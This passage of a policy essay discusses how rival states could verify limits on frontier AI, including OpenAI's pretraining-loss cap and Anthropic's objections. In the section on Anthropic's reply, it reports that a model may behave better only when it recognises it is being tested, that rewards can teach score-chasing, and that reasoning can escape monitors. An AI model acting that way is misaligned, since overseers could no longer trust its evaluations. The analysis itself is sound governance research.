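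The more dangerous models may be the unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published on 4 December, lists three internal models from August, September and November. The newest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A foreign government that tested only public products would have missed that difference, and in theory such hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. The same article reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Postponing pretraining slows development more directly than holding back releases does, but a rival could not tell from outside whether it had happened.

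A rule also becomes harder to enforce once a model has been trained. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, so Lamberth and Scharre consider training the best stage for controls. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and Meta's LLaMA leaked onto a public message board.

Weapons are harder still, because an army can change their software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider several ways round this:

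- Inspectors could attach devices that raise an alarm whenever the software changes. But an innocent update on the eve of a war would set off the same alarm as a breach, and might help to start the fighting.
- Manufacturers could build the permitted software into hardware that nobody can rewrite. An army would then be unable to fix faults quickly, or to adapt when the enemy changed tactics.
- States could limit visible features instead, as a ban on all small armed drones would. Cold War treaties did this by restricting whole classes of missile, because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.
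- States could regulate behaviour instead of software, for instance how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel and how it must signal before using force.

Rules on behaviour suit peacetime encounters between American and Chinese forces in the Pacific, because each navy would see a violation as it happened and neither would have to reveal any code. Such rules don't help with a wartime drone strike, where observers cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person approved the attack, or with nuclear command, where there is nothing to observe until it is too late.

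### OpenAI's proposal for a cap

Companies have gone further than governments in discussing what a limit on frontier AI would measure. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It would be based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of documents before developers refine it with other methods.

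The model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale, and would be 4 and 2 for these models.

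Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One advance he says would be enough is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He says that abilities nobody had predicted have appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects another change between 0.70 and 0.68.

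OpenAI's models are close to that range. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November scores 0.732. Another drop of the same size would bring OpenAI's score to about 0.70.

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, including that developers use different test texts and that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan leaves open how to measure the safety milestone and who would verify it.

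### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and published Anthropic's in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed limit. The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers to difficult tasks. It can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all:

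| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own test | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from stages after pretraining. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between the two models, which came out almost three years apart.

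Kaplan also expects companies to distort the measure once it becomes a limit. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, and then recover the model's ability with reinforcement learning. Making a finished model look worse is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

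Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be brilliant, but it would give zero probability to every token containing a Z. Since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite, and it would satisfy any cap. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that began training its models to predict several tokens at once, because the change might be an honest improvement or a way round the rule.

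Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, he compares four recent Claude models on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being watched. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and he concedes that better-pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors unable to read it.

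He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports. Self-interest does not obviously explain his preference. Fable 5.2 scores 3 points above GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index, so a ceiling on that index might well bind Anthropic first. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.)

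Kaplan's figures show that a cap on loss would be incomplete, but Larsen and colleagues would still support one because it would slow development and companies could add other limits later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap stopped companies from using them. If those methods doubled efficiency every six months, a company that abandoned the cap after a year could immediately train as if it had four times as many chips.

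Among American companies, that might mean sudden progress. Between the United States and China, it would also increase the reward for cheating and shorten the warning, the two conditions that made Aschenbrenner doubt any treaty. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into training methods as well. That would reduce the build-up, but a government can hide a new idea much more easily than it can hide a data centre.

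Checking a loss cap also faces Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Anthropic's figure of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's 0.761 for Astra can't be compared because they come from different tests. Larsen and colleagues think an outside party could fairly easily build a shared test. But to catch manipulation, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had concealed. American companies might allow an evaluator such as METR to do that, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access.

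### Why counting operations has a similar problem

Most existing rules measure computing power instead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for frontier models at a total of 10²⁶ calculations used in training. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), this measure was attractive because, when capability came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could find the leading developers by tracking chips and electricity, and roughly predict what the next model could do.

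That link has weakened. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that figure. A limit of 10²⁶ operations might therefore not slow any developer down.

A lower threshold would help only for a time. Since June, Anthropic has asked for one of 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency doubled every nine months, as it once did in image recognition, work that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss (a measure of a model's prediction error) to computing power alone because loss reflects gains in efficiency.

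Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies also use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, none of which is counted in the size of a single pretraining run. A limit on all the chips a company uses for research would therefore be harder to evade than a limit on one run. But to enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers, and they couldn't do that just by counting chips.

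### What each side could check now

The judgements below assume that neither government admits the other's inspectors.

| Rule | Could a rival check it? | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reports of AI incidents | Yes | Regular exercises |
| Keep uncrewed ships at a distance in peacetime | Yes | Agreed signals |
| Do not release models with certain dangerous abilities | Mostly | Better tests for hidden abilities |
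| Limit the number of very large data centres | Partly | A register of chips |
| Cap training by loss or computing power | No | Ways to verify a run without revealing it |
| Limit unreleased models | No | Evaluators whom both sides trust |
| Have a person approve each strike | No | Software that an army cannot change unseen |
| Have a person decide on nuclear launch | No | Little, but cheating brings little gain |

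The rules that a rival can check now would do little to slow the development of the most advanced AI or to keep machines from choosing human targets. They are still worth having, because they could prevent an accident at sea or a misread cyberattack from becoming a war. Of the rules that nobody can check, the one on nuclear launch is the most likely to last.

The most useful research would lower *c*, the access that inspectors need. Lamberth and Scharre mention methods that might one day confirm what a program does without revealing the program. Such a method would let an inspector confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit without learning anything about the code or data. Both governments would have to trust the equipment used for the check, so engineers from both would probably have to build it together or be free to take copies of it apart.

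In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to check compliance. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new verification rules. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar, starting with a small data centre and a model of no military or commercial value. One team would either train the model or merely run it, and the other would try to tell from the outside which it was doing.
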